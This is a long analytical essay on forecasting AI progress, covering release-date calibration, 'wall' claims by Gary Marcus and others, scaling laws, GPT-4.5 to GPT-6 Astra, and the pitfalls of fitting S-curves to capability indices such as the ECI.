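Missing all three dates is only weak evidence of bad forecasting. A perfectly calibrated forecaster's 50% ranges would miss all three with a probability of 0.5³, or one in eight. A bad forecaster, whose 50% ranges contain the true date only a quarter of the time, would miss all three with a probability of 42%. Three misses are therefore a little over three times as likely from the bad forecaster.

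A standard statistical test would need about 25 releases to detect the bad forecaster four times out of five. OpenAI's whole-number generations have come about 20 months apart on average, so 25 releases would take around forty years.

More markets on the same model add little evidence about calibration. A single release date settled all ten deadlines in Manifold's GPT-5 series, so they weren't ten independent tests. The forecasts also came from different groups at different distances from the event, so it isn't clear whose calibration the three cases would measure. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, commissioned 111 Metaculus questions on AI progress in 2019, and an analysis done for it had 69 clearly resolved questions to work with by June 2023. A forecaster who wants to know whether to trust their own probabilities should score them on a set of that size, covering several companies and many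 kinds of event.

The three misses can help forecasters decide how wide a range to give. The actual wait from the time of the forecast was about 1.6 times the median forecast wait for GPT-4, 2.5 times for GPT-5 and 0.6 times for GPT-6. If the next ratio comes from the same process, it has a 50% chance of falling between the lowest and highest of these. A forecaster whose median for GPT-7 is a year away should then give a 50% range of roughly 7 to 30 months, which is much wider than any of the ranges Metaculus users gave.

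## Checking claims that progress has hit a wall

While forecasters kept predicting later dates for GPT-5, other people concluded that the model was late because AI had stopped improving. Critics have made similar claims since 2022, and company leaders have denied them just as confidently. Much of the disagreement comes from the word "wall", which people use for at least five different things. It helps to know what a claim's author thinks has stopped before weighing the evidence for it.

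| What has supposedly stopped | How to measure it | What happened after GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Falling prediction error | Loss on a fixed set of text | Fell slowly until early 2026, then much faster |
| Gains from pre-training alone | Scores of models without reasoning training | GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o, but by less than OpenAI had hoped |
| Rising scores on one test | That test's own scale | MMLU scores levelled off near the maximum |
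| Gains per dollar | Improvement divided by cost | Poor for pre-training in 2024 and 2025, good for post-training |
| Rising capability overall | An index of many tests, such as the ECI | Barely moved for 11 months, then rose 16 points in the next 10 |

Any one of these can stop while the others continue. For example, a company could keep reducing prediction error, but at a price no customer would pay.

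Critics who say progress has hit a wall often also mean that current methods will never produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Rising scores don't refute this second claim, because a method can improve for years and still fall short of AGI.

### Why diminishing returns are not a plateau

Critics often cite diminishing returns as evidence of a wall, but scaling laws predict diminishing returns from the first model onwards. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI fitted such laws to language models and found an exponent for compute of about 0.05. With that exponent, ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part of the loss by

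10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89

which is a cut of about 11%. Every tenfold increase brings the same percentage cut, whatever the starting point.

| Compute | Reducible error | Error removed since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | – |
| 10 | 0.891 | 0.109 |
| 100 | 0.794 | 0.097 |
| 1,000 | 0.708 | 0.086 |
| 10,000 | 0.631 | 0.077 |

At a constant price of compute, each row costs ten times as much as the one above it and removes slightly less error. The error removed per dollar therefore falls about elevenfold at every step, and halving the reducible error takes about a million times the compute. This is expensive, but it isn't a plateau, because each tenfold increase in compute still cuts the remaining reducible error by the same percentage. Progress in reducing prediction error would have hit a wall if losses were clearly above the curve and stayed there however much compute a developer added.

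Gwern made a similar point in November 2024, in a comment on Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*. He wrote that researchers already knew about the diminishing returns, had measured them, and used the resulting formulas to design their models. Pointing out diminishing returns therefore doesn't contradict what believers in scaling already think.

### What happened to prediction error

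For years outsiders could only guess whether the loss of the leading models was still falling. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's own measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He used log-perplexity, another name for the loss, and proposed it as a common measure for all developers.

*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and says OpenAI has since got below 0.8. A loss of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct next fragment of text a probability of about 40%. At 0.76, that probability is about 47%, only about seven percentage points higher, but Pachocki says a model at about that loss was the one that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

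Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, looked at the 13 models in OpenAI's data. The loss fell throughout, by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times faster. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took this as support for his claim throughout 2025 that pre-training was still improving but had become too boring to attract attention.

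The slow stretch still needs explaining, because most claims of a wall appeared during it. One likely reason is that developers weren't scaling up much. Epoch AI found that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. With an exponent of 0.05, tripling compute should cut the reducible error by about 5%. OpenAI's loss fell by 0.022 a year, which adds up to about 6% of GPT-4's level over those two and a half years.

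The match is partly luck, because Kaplan's exponent was fitted to different text, some of GPT-4's loss was irreducible, and better training methods should also have lowered the loss. But it shows that a slow fall in loss doesn't prove that the scaling law has broken.

OpenAI's data also have a weakness, because the test text comes from the company's codebase and a developer could lower the loss on it just by training on more code. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training compute instead of dates, which would test the scaling law much more directly.

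### Gary Marcus in 2022 and 2024

The best-known claim that progress has hit a wall predates ChatGPT. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 Nautilus article by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, was more cautious than its title. Marcus wrote that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on which all GPT models depend, was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns".

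Marcus argued that predicting words isn't the same as understanding them, so a falling loss proves little. In one of his examples, someone adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continues the story by having them drink it and die. He compared scaling laws to Moore's law, a trend in chip production that held for decades and then arguably slowed. Research on models larger than GPT-3 had also found that scaling began to falter on truthfulness, reasoning and common sense.

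His remedy was to combine neural networks with symbol manipulation, the older approach in which a program applies explicit rules to symbols, as in algebra. He pointed to a 2021 contest in the dungeon game NetHack, where a purely symbolic program beat the best neural networks by about three to one.

Prominent researchers mostly responded with ridicule. *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, 2025) quotes Sam Altman's "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic". Scott Alexander gave a more useful answer. He had predicted that developers would quickly fix the flaws in current AI systems, citing as evidence that later versions of GPT no longer made most of the mistakes on Marcus's own lists. Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling* quotes Marcus's reply. Marcus granted that the chance of a correct answer to any given example had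 gone up, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3, but thought the underlying problem remained.

A year after the essay, OpenAI released GPT-4. Its loss was very close to the scaling law's prediction, and Marcus himself later called it vastly better than GPT-3. The 2022 essay was therefore wrong, or at best years too early, as a claim about prediction error or overall capability.

Marcus's essay holds up better as a claim about reliability and AGI. He told Communications of the ACM that it was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. In *Five ways in which the last 3 months*, he wrote that he had published it "too soon", though he seems to have meant that the world wasn't ready for it.

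Marcus supported his next major claim with MMLU scores. In April 2024, his *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns* reported huge jumps from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but only a small one from GPT-4 to the new GPT-4 Turbo. He saw the obvious objection that the test's ceiling limits further gains. A model at 85% can't gain another 30 points on a test that ends at 100%, and because some questions are faulty, the practical limit may be about 95%.

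So he looked for a test with more room for higher scores and chose Connections, a New York Times word puzzle. Scores followed the same pattern, with a big gain from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 and a modest one from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. He also noted that five to seven models had reached GPT-4's level and none was clearly ahead.

This was a decent reading of the evidence at the time. The ECI, which was created later, also shows almost no gain between March 2023 and February 2024. Marcus was also right to dispute the claim that AI capabilities were doubling every 5 to 14 months, because the study behind it had measured how quickly the compute needed for a *fixed* level of performance was halving.

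His mistake was to compare steps of different kinds and sizes. GPT-4 came 34 months after GPT-3 and used roughly 100 times the compute, while GPT-4 Turbo was an update 13 months after GPT-4. Both sides should have expected a smaller gain from the smaller step. The best models improved again later that year, mostly because of a kind of training that his graphs could not have shown, since OpenAI hadn't released a reasoning model yet.

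### Orion and the argument of November 2024

The critics' best evidence came from inside OpenAI. In November 2024, The Information reported that improvement in the "basic building blocks" of products like ChatGPT appeared to be slowing. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*, Orion improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. It was better at language but not reliably better at programming, and it might cost more to run.

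OpenAI's researchers partly blamed a shortage of good training data. The company had started to train on text written by its own models, and one employee worried that Orion would come to resemble those models.

The claim became stronger as others repeated it. The Information's headline was about the *rate* of improvement in GPT models, and its article said OpenAI was working on new techniques to make up for the slowdown. The Decoder wrote that language models seemed to have "hit a ceiling". Within days, Marcus called the report proof that he had been right all along in *CONFIRMED*. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who said that companies kept adding chips at the same rate without getting smarter models.

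Ilya Sutskever's comments mattered more, because as OpenAI's chief scientist he had been one of the strongest believers in scaling. TIME reported that he now said the gains from bigger pre-training runs had levelled off, but he didn't say that AI had stopped improving. *Is AI progress slowing down?*, by Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor, quotes him as saying that "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever".

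Altman answered Marcus on X with "there is no wall". Anthropic told TIME that it had seen no "deviations from scaling laws". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on a podcast that people had raised such arguments at every stage of scaling, most recently about running out of data. He had seen this often enough to think scaling would probably continue.

The two sides' claims were mostly compatible. Anthropic's statement was about the curve that links compute to loss, and a model can match that curve exactly and still disappoint its users. Sutskever and The Information were talking about how much better a larger pre-trained model is in practice. Altman's four-word statement was ambiguous. If he meant overall capability, he was right, and OpenAI announced o3 the next month.

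Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, gave TIME a more modest explanation. After talking to people at OpenAI and Anthropic, he thought they had expected far too much, such as a model that could already write a PhD thesis. He also pointed out that a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute would need up to a million chips, more than any existing cluster had. Nobody had yet trained a model with that much compute, so whether another hundredfold increase would still improve models remained untested.

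### Should anyone have trusted the insiders?

Narayanan and colleagues thought the episode showed how little insiders' forecasts are worth. Until that autumn, industry leaders had assured everyone that making models bigger would keep working. Within about a month, many of them were saying that the future lay in letting models think for longer, though very little new information had come out in between.

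The main reason given for distrusting claims on either side is that the speakers had money at stake. Sutskever had an incentive to praise scaling while OpenAI was raising funds for it. By late 2024 he ran a start-up with much less computing power than its rivals, so it suited him if scaling no longer mattered. It suited Altman and Amodei if scaling still mattered. Amodei said Anthropic would have "failed deeply as a company" if it couldn't produce more powerful models.

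Insiders see unreleased models, but Narayanan and colleagues think this puts them at most a few months ahead of outsiders. Altman's remark fits that estimate, since he probably knew about o3 when he made it. A few months' notice helps someone betting on the next release, but it hardly improves a three-year forecast.

They were equally critical of people who declared scaling dead. A company might hold back a large model because the training run had failed for technical reasons, because the model was only slightly better, or because engineers were still trying to improve it. Outsiders can't tell these reasons apart, since in each case they see no release. They concluded that model scaling might or might not have reached its limit, which was more accurate than either camp's view.

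### GPT-4.5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, cites two former employees who said that the company had meant to call it GPT-5, but that it didn't improve enough across the board to justify the name. It cost developers 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Early users found it weaker than OpenAI's reasoning models in mathematics, programming and logic, and Altman had warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". In the paper published with the model, OpenAI wrote that it was "not a frontier model", but deleted the line a few hours later.

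GPT-4.5 solved about four times as many of the competition problems as GPT-4o, and neither model had reasoning training. GPT-4.5's ECI score was also 11 points above GPT-4's. Marcus called the model a "nothing burger", which is too harsh if the question is whether pre-training still helped.

Outside estimates put GPT-4.5's training compute at roughly ten times GPT-4's. Under the old rule that each generation uses a hundred times the compute of the last, that is about half a generation, because two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one. The final name was therefore more accurate than the one OpenAI had planned, and the scaling laws gave no reason to expect a full generation's improvement.

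The model did much worse on gains per dollar. Its ECI score was about five points below the best score of December 2024, so customers could get more capable models elsewhere, often for much less. The Information's report about Orion had therefore been right, and people had reason to be disappointed. But they were wrong to judge the whole field by OpenAI's largest model, because the frontier by then consisted of reasoning models.

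Kahn described GPT-4.5 as the last model OpenAI would build by its old method of ever larger pre-training. Many people drew the same conclusion in 2025, but the later losses suggest that the growth of pre-training had only paused.

### GPT-5 and the smaller training run

The bad launch of GPT-5 in August 2025 restarted the argument over whether progress had hit a wall. According to Marcus, the dominant reaction was "major disappointment", and 3,000 people successfully petitioned OpenAI to bring back an older model. The petition is poor evidence of a plateau because it came from a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and people can prefer an older chatbot's manner even when the new one is more capable.

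Better evidence of a wall was that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which suggested that bigger runs might no longer work.

Epoch AI argues that additional compute had begun to improve models much more when used for post-training than for pre-training. Until about September 2024, most developers used around 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling the compute for post-training helped at least as much as tripling it for pre-training, and took far less additional compute.

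Epoch AI illustrates this with round numbers, supposing that GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would add $400 million, while tripling the post-training would add only $4 million. With the new methods, a developer could match GPT-4.5 by spending the same $2 million on post-training and only $20 million on pre-training.

| | Pre-training | Post-training | Total |
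|---|---|---|---|
| Old methods | $200 million | $2 million | $202 million |
| New methods, same performance | $20 million | $2 million | $22 million |

These figures cover only the final training run and are not OpenAI's real costs. The tenfold saving is also a rough estimate that varies by benchmark. OpenAI's total spending on R&D compute was on track to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

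OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a large model, and people have to design good training tasks for it. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been waiting for a model called GPT-5 since 2023.

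In August 2025, Epoch AI's account and a wall in pre-training both explained the facts well, so a sceptic could reasonably object that OpenAI had already tried a bigger model and got GPT-4.5. But the two explanations led to different predictions. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon run out of easy post-training gains and go back to larger runs. OpenAI did train GPT-6 Astra in its largest run so far, and the loss of its models began to fall much faster in the same year.

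Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives an even clearer example of capability rising without better pre-training. On a capability index, o3 scored 149 and GPT-4o only 127, even though their pre-training losses were almost equal. Lorica credits reinforcement learning with a large part of the difference. Anyone tracking only the loss would have mistaken one of the largest score improvements since GPT-4 for a plateau.

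### The promise that GPT-5 had to meet

Much of the disappointment came from what OpenAI had promised. In March 2024 Altman said on a podcast that the next model would improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. After the Orion report, the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge said he had been wrong.

Altman's forecast deserves the same test as Marcus's. He named no model, date or measure, so even someone who knew the future couldn't have said whether he was right. If he meant Orion, as seems likely, he was wrong by OpenAI's own account, since the company named the model GPT-4.5, only half a version above GPT-4.

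If the forecast was about whatever OpenAI eventually called GPT-5, he came much closer. By METR's measurements, the length of task a model could complete doubled about 5.2 times from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 4.6 times from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The second gap was five months shorter, so the doublings came slightly faster. This is only one measure, and it can't be checked against the ECI, whose data don't go back to GPT-3.

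Even so, most of the improvement came from reasoning training, not from the larger pre-training run that OpenAI had apparently been counting on. Altman was roughly right about the size of the jump, but he was either wrong or lucky about how it would happen, and he didn't say it would take 17 months. An investor who had put money into bigger clusters because of his remark would have had reason to worry for a year.

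Amodei's forecast that scaling would probably continue has held up better, partly because it was more cautious. The losses of OpenAI's models, at least, did keep falling. Anthropic's forecasts about its own products were less reliable. In June 2024 it said it would update Opus, its largest model, later that year. By November Amodei would no longer give a date, and the year ended without an update.

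### Toby Ord on reinforcement learning

In October 2025 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, made a more precise argument than any of these. Even if post-training had kept progress going after pre-training slowed down, he thought its easy gains were almost over.

Ord used charts that OpenAI had published for o1 and o3. On a mathematics competition test, letting a model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. To get the same gain from more reinforcement learning, OpenAI would have needed about 10,000 times as much of it, which is four tenfold increases instead of two.

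He then compared both with pre-training. Earlier research suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times as much thinking to match one with 100 times the training compute, the increase that used to mark a new generation. A thousandfold increase is three tenfold steps, and reinforcement learning needs twice as many, so it would take about a million times as much reinforcement learning to get the same improvement.

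Developers hadn't noticed how much extra compute reinforcement learning needs for each improvement, because they had started with so little of it. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by (1 + 10)/2, or 5.5. Ord estimated that the leading companies were close to that point. He expected reinforcement learning to produce perhaps one more jump beyond GPT-5, with later gains coming mainly from longer thinking, which customers pay for each time they use the model.

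This is a strong claim about gains per dollar, but the evidence for it is weaker than the arithmetic. Ord had to read the slopes off charts from which OpenAI had removed the compute figures, and most of the slopes came from a single kind of mathematics test. He also held the training methods fixed, although better tasks and algorithms could increase the gains from each unit of reinforcement learning.

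He may still be right about reinforcement learning, because later benchmark scores don't show which part of training produced the gain. His broader expectation that progress from compute would slow looks wrong so far. He had assumed that pre-training had stalled as well, but about four months later OpenAI's pre-training losses began their steepest fall on record.

### What the critics say in 2026

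Marcus no longer argues that the models have stopped improving. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, he called it "pretty impressive" and noted several reports that it was a genuine advance (Marcus, 2026, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*). After the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in November with the help of Anthropic's Claude, Marcus called the news "truly, genuinely amazing", but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months and that a real AGI wouldn't have needed him (Marcus, 2026, *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*).

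He also sees Astra as a victory for his side of the old argument. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a model must work out unfamiliar environments, found that Astra wrote itself a compact symbolic description of each one. Marcus had called for symbolic models of the world for almost a decade. In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he argues that the big companies have quietly added symbolic methods to their products while still claiming that scaling is enough.

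Marcus said in 2022 that pure deep learning needed help. Whether Astra shows he was right depends on where the symbols come from. If OpenAI's engineers built in a symbolic component, he was right. If a neural network learned during training to write useful notes to itself, this looks more like a win for the researchers he was criticising. Marcus complains, fairly, that OpenAI hasn't explained enough about how the system works for outsiders to tell.

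His main argument is now about money. Marcus (2026), in *The great Generative AI unraveling*, points to a report that the Claude 5.5 family cost $10 billion to develop, and to price wars that leave little room for profit. He has warned since August 2023, before the models got better, that generative AI might turn out to be a financial dud. He allows that reliability may be improving, but doubts that it will improve fast enough to justify the trillions that investors are putting in. Checking that claim requires looking at the companies' revenues and costs, since they could lose money even while their models improve.

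## Why a ceiling cannot be read off a rising curve

In 2024 Gary Marcus drew his conclusion from a series of test scores that had nearly stopped rising, while people who expected AI to keep improving extended a longer series upwards. Both were trying to predict the end of a curve from its beginning, which is nearly impossible for one very common kind of curve, even with good data.

### The logistic curve

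Growth that has a limit often follows an S shape. It starts slowly, speeds up, slows down again and levels off, as the total number of cases in an epidemic usually does. The simplest S-shaped curve is the logistic curve, for which

growth per unit of time = r·y·(1 − y/K)

Here y is the current level, r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling, the level that y approaches but never passes. While y is tiny compared with K, the bracket is almost 1 and y grows exponentially at rate r. As y gets close to K, the bracket shrinks to zero and growth stops. Growth is fastest at the inflection point, where y is half of K and the curve stops speeding up and starts slowing down. If the level at time 0 is y₀, the level at time t is

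y(t) = K / (1 + (K/y₀ − 1)·e^(−rt))

The table compares two curves that both start at 1 with r = 1. One has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000.

| Time | Ceiling 100 | Ceiling 1,000 | Lead of the higher curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 6% |
| 3 | 16.9 | 19.7 | 17% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 51.8 | 46% |
| 5 | 60.0 | 129.3 | 116% |
| 6 | 80.3 | 287.7 | 258% |

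Two growth curves with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are only 6% apart at time 2, though they are easy to tell apart by time 6. At a level of 7, the ceiling of 100 slows growth by 7% and the ceiling of 1,000 slows it by 0.7%. A forecaster would have to measure growth very accurately to notice the difference.

Real measurements have errors. Suppose a forecaster takes five readings, evenly spaced from time 0 to time 2, each with a typical error of 10%, and already knows the starting level, that r is 1, and that the ceiling is either 100 or 1,000. Even the best possible method would pick the right ceiling only about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing at random.

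Forecasters normally have to estimate r as well, which makes the ceiling even harder to estimate. A curve with a ceiling of 100 and r = 1.03 stays within 1.5% of the curve with a ceiling of 1,000 and r = 1 up to time 2. A curve with no ceiling and r = 0.997 fits even better. The five readings therefore determine r to within a few per cent but leave K anywhere from 100 to infinity.

Statisticians get the same result with more careful methods. In *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), simulated data from the early and middle parts of a logistic curve gave an extremely wide confidence region when the ceiling had to be estimated. The same data gave a tighter region for the growth rate and starting level than an equal number of points spread over the whole curve.

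### What happens when people fit one anyway

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, collected cases in which people had used S-shaped curves, or sigmoids, to forecast. They found two typical errors. The fitted curve tends to put the inflection point close to the date of the forecast, and the estimate of the ceiling is very uncertain. Early estimates of the ceiling also tend towards twice the level at the time.

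Their simulated epidemic shows the first error. As they refitted a logistic curve to new cases, the estimated inflection point kept moving later along with the forecast date, until the epidemic reached its real inflection point.

Forecasts of "peak oil" failed in a similar way for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others kept predicting an imminent peak while production kept rising, even though oil is finite and there were plenty of data. A peer-reviewed paper from July 2020 forecast a worldwide total of 14.12 million COVID-19 infections, but by September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

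More precise data don't always help to find a ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves that grow exponentially until they reach half their ceiling and only then begin to slow. Below that point, curves with the same growth rate and different ceilings are identical, so even infinitely many perfect measurements could not tell them apart. Something similar can happen with a new product if the first buyers are enthusiasts and later buyers behave differently, because sales to the enthusiasts contain no information about the later buyers.

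Outside knowledge helps more. In one simulation, the researchers took five noisy readings before the inflection point of a curve whose true ceiling was 1, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate of the ceiling was 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate, and 1.04 when they knew it. These averages make the method look better than it is, because the researchers had assumed in advance that the ceiling was between 0 and 2, a range whose midpoint is the true value. More generally, they recommend finding the ceiling from independent evidence, such as the size of the population a disease can infect.

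### An S-curve for AI

METR found that AI models' time horizons, the lengths of task they complete half the time, had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. It also tried an S-curve and found an inflection point far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and got an inflection point of 6 June 2025, which had already passed.

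The paper's logistic fit implies a ceiling of roughly three and a half hours, though the paper does not state one. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point, which the fit places in June 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about 1.7 hours.

Newer models soon passed the implied ceiling. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the fit, had a time horizon of 4.8 hours in the METR data that Epoch AI republished. That was weak evidence against the curve, because the estimate's margin of error ran from about 2 to 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026, the month Ge and colleagues published their paper, with a time horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its 95% interval, 5.3 hours, was well above the ceiling.

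The S-curve had fitted the past very well, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison is misleading, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Each curve did well on the kind of error it was fitted to minimise. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, so the newest models, with horizons of an hour or more, almost entirely determined the fit. METR fitted the logarithm of the time horizon, so a twofold error for GPT-2 counted as much as a twofold error for GPT-5.

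The paper also fitted a model in which a base model's ability and its reasoning ability each follow an S-curve and are multiplied together. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for the base model and June 2026 for reasoning. This model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, so results from early 2026 could do little to distinguish them. The base-model curve already looks doubtful, because OpenAI's pre-training loss started falling about seven times faster in February 2026, which should not have happened if base models were levelling off after November 2024.

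Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and said that data alone could not rule out either view. They presented their work mainly as showing that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile. They were right about that, but their own curve failed, which shows that forecasts of a ceiling are at least as fragile.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a "hall of fame" of such mistakes. The other entries are United Nations forecasts that falling birth rates would soon level off, and yearly forecasts that the growth of solar power would soon stop. A list of famous failures can't show how often people correctly predict that a trend will flatten, but it shows that knowing a trend must end someday helps little in predicting when.

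### What the ECI would have predicted in May 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index is a good test of the opposite habit, extending a nearly flat line. Nobody could have used the index to make such a forecast at the time, because it did not exist yet.

GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and GPT-4o scored 128.8 in May 2024, a gain of 2.2 points a year. Extending that line to 17 December 2024, when OpenAI released the full version of o1, gives 130.1, but o1 scored 142.7. At the earlier rate, models would not have reached that score until the middle of 2030.

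Measurement error cannot explain a miss of this size. The 90% intervals run from 120.8 to 130.1 for GPT-4 and from 124.2 to 130.7 for GPT-4o. These intervals are compatible with a wide range of slopes, including a decline, but even the steepest line, from the bottom of the first interval to the top of the second, reaches only 135.7 by December. The bottom of o1's interval is 140.9.

New training methods explain only part of the 12.6-point gap. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had no reasoning training, scored 135.2 the same month, five points above the extended line. So about five points of the gap came from ordinary models improving faster than they had before May 2024. OpenAI's switch to reasoning probably accounts for most of the rest.

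### Where the trend changed

Epoch AI now fits two straight lines to the models that had the best score when they came out. The line for non-reasoning models rises by 6 points a year from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. The line for reasoning models starts in September 2024 with o1-mini and rises by 14 points a year. It also starts nearly 5 points above the other line, so reasoning brought a jump as well as faster growth.

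In an earlier analysis, with data up to December 2025, Epoch AI dated the change differently. It fitted a line with a single bend, and the best fit put the bend at 8 April 2024. The slope was 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before the first reasoning model came out.

The April date is probably earlier because this method made the two lines meet. If scores jump in September and then rise faster, a continuous line can follow them only by bending before September. The earlier analysis also used models from before 2023. In both versions, the speed of progress roughly doubled or better, but the two dates support different explanations, and a reader who saw only the April date might not think of reasoning models.

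Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the acceleration more thoroughly. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. They hid the later data, checked how well each curve predicted it, and repeated this with a little more data each time. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on three measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and a combined index of mathematics tests. Reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as non-reasoning models.

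On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, a single straight line fit best, showing no acceleration. Models there get only five attempts and no outside tools, a setup developers haven't focused on in training. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change.

Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the two lines, which is the same problem as with the S-curve. The data showed that progress had sped up, but not whether it would continue at a steady rate or keep accelerating. The three measures that sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Most of the eight curves could not have shown a slowdown, because the researchers had restricted them to steady or accelerating growth.

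### Mythos and the models of November 2026

Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 raised the question of whether progress was speeding up again. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that Mythos represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes internal tests. Outside estimates put its score on Epoch AI's index at about 161, roughly on trend.

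The table compares several models with the reasoning line that Epoch AI fitted to models released up to June 2026. Epoch AI published the last two scores in a newsletter on 11 November.

| Model | Release or announcement | ECI | Trend line on that date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.0 | 157.1 | −2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | about 161 (outside estimate) | 159.5 | about +1.5 |
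| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 | +0.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 163.7 | −2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 169 | 165.3 | about +4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November | 174 | 167.9 | about +6 |

The Mythos jump looks much smaller here because Anthropic had been behind. Opus 4.6 was two points below the line, so Mythos needed to gain about four points in two months just to reach it. GPT-5.5 Pro scored the same as Mythos or slightly higher 16 days later.

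Todd considers four explanations for the jump on Anthropic's index. It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up. Anthropic may have increased its training compute by an unusually large amount, which it couldn't keep repeating. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. Models may have learned general skills that help with long tasks of every kind, in which case progress should keep accelerating. Or AI may have helped Anthropic's researchers improve models much faster.

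Todd thought the first two were the most plausible. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive, but an outside estimate was 1.6 times. Because research also needs computing power, a 1.6-fold productivity gain would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast. He suggested waiting to see whether the next one or two big models were also above trend.

Fable 5, which has the same kind of abilities as Mythos, was almost exactly on the line in June. No other model in the data beat it before September, so someone looking at the index in late August would have seen that the best score had not moved for eleven weeks and might have suspected a plateau. Then GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had been holding back for safety work, raised the best score by more than six points.

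Fable 5.2 is the strongest evidence of a further acceleration. Its score is at the upper edge of the 90% interval for that date, and a new record would score that high only about one time in twenty if the old trend line still held. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it eight days later. But competing models released within days of each other aren't independent tests, and announcing a new trend from these two could repeat the mistake of April.

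### Other ways to misread the record

Records change only when someone releases a better model, so the frontier rises in steps. GPT-4 stayed at the top of the ECI for about a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and the second-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and July 2026, with a median lead of about seven weeks.

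GPT-4 started so far ahead that its rivals took a year to catch up, and they could improve a lot in that time without raising the record. Anthropic's scores rose by 7 points between Claude 2 in July 2023 and Claude 3 Opus the next February, while the record rose by 0.3. When one company starts far ahead, it helps to track each company's best model as well as the record.

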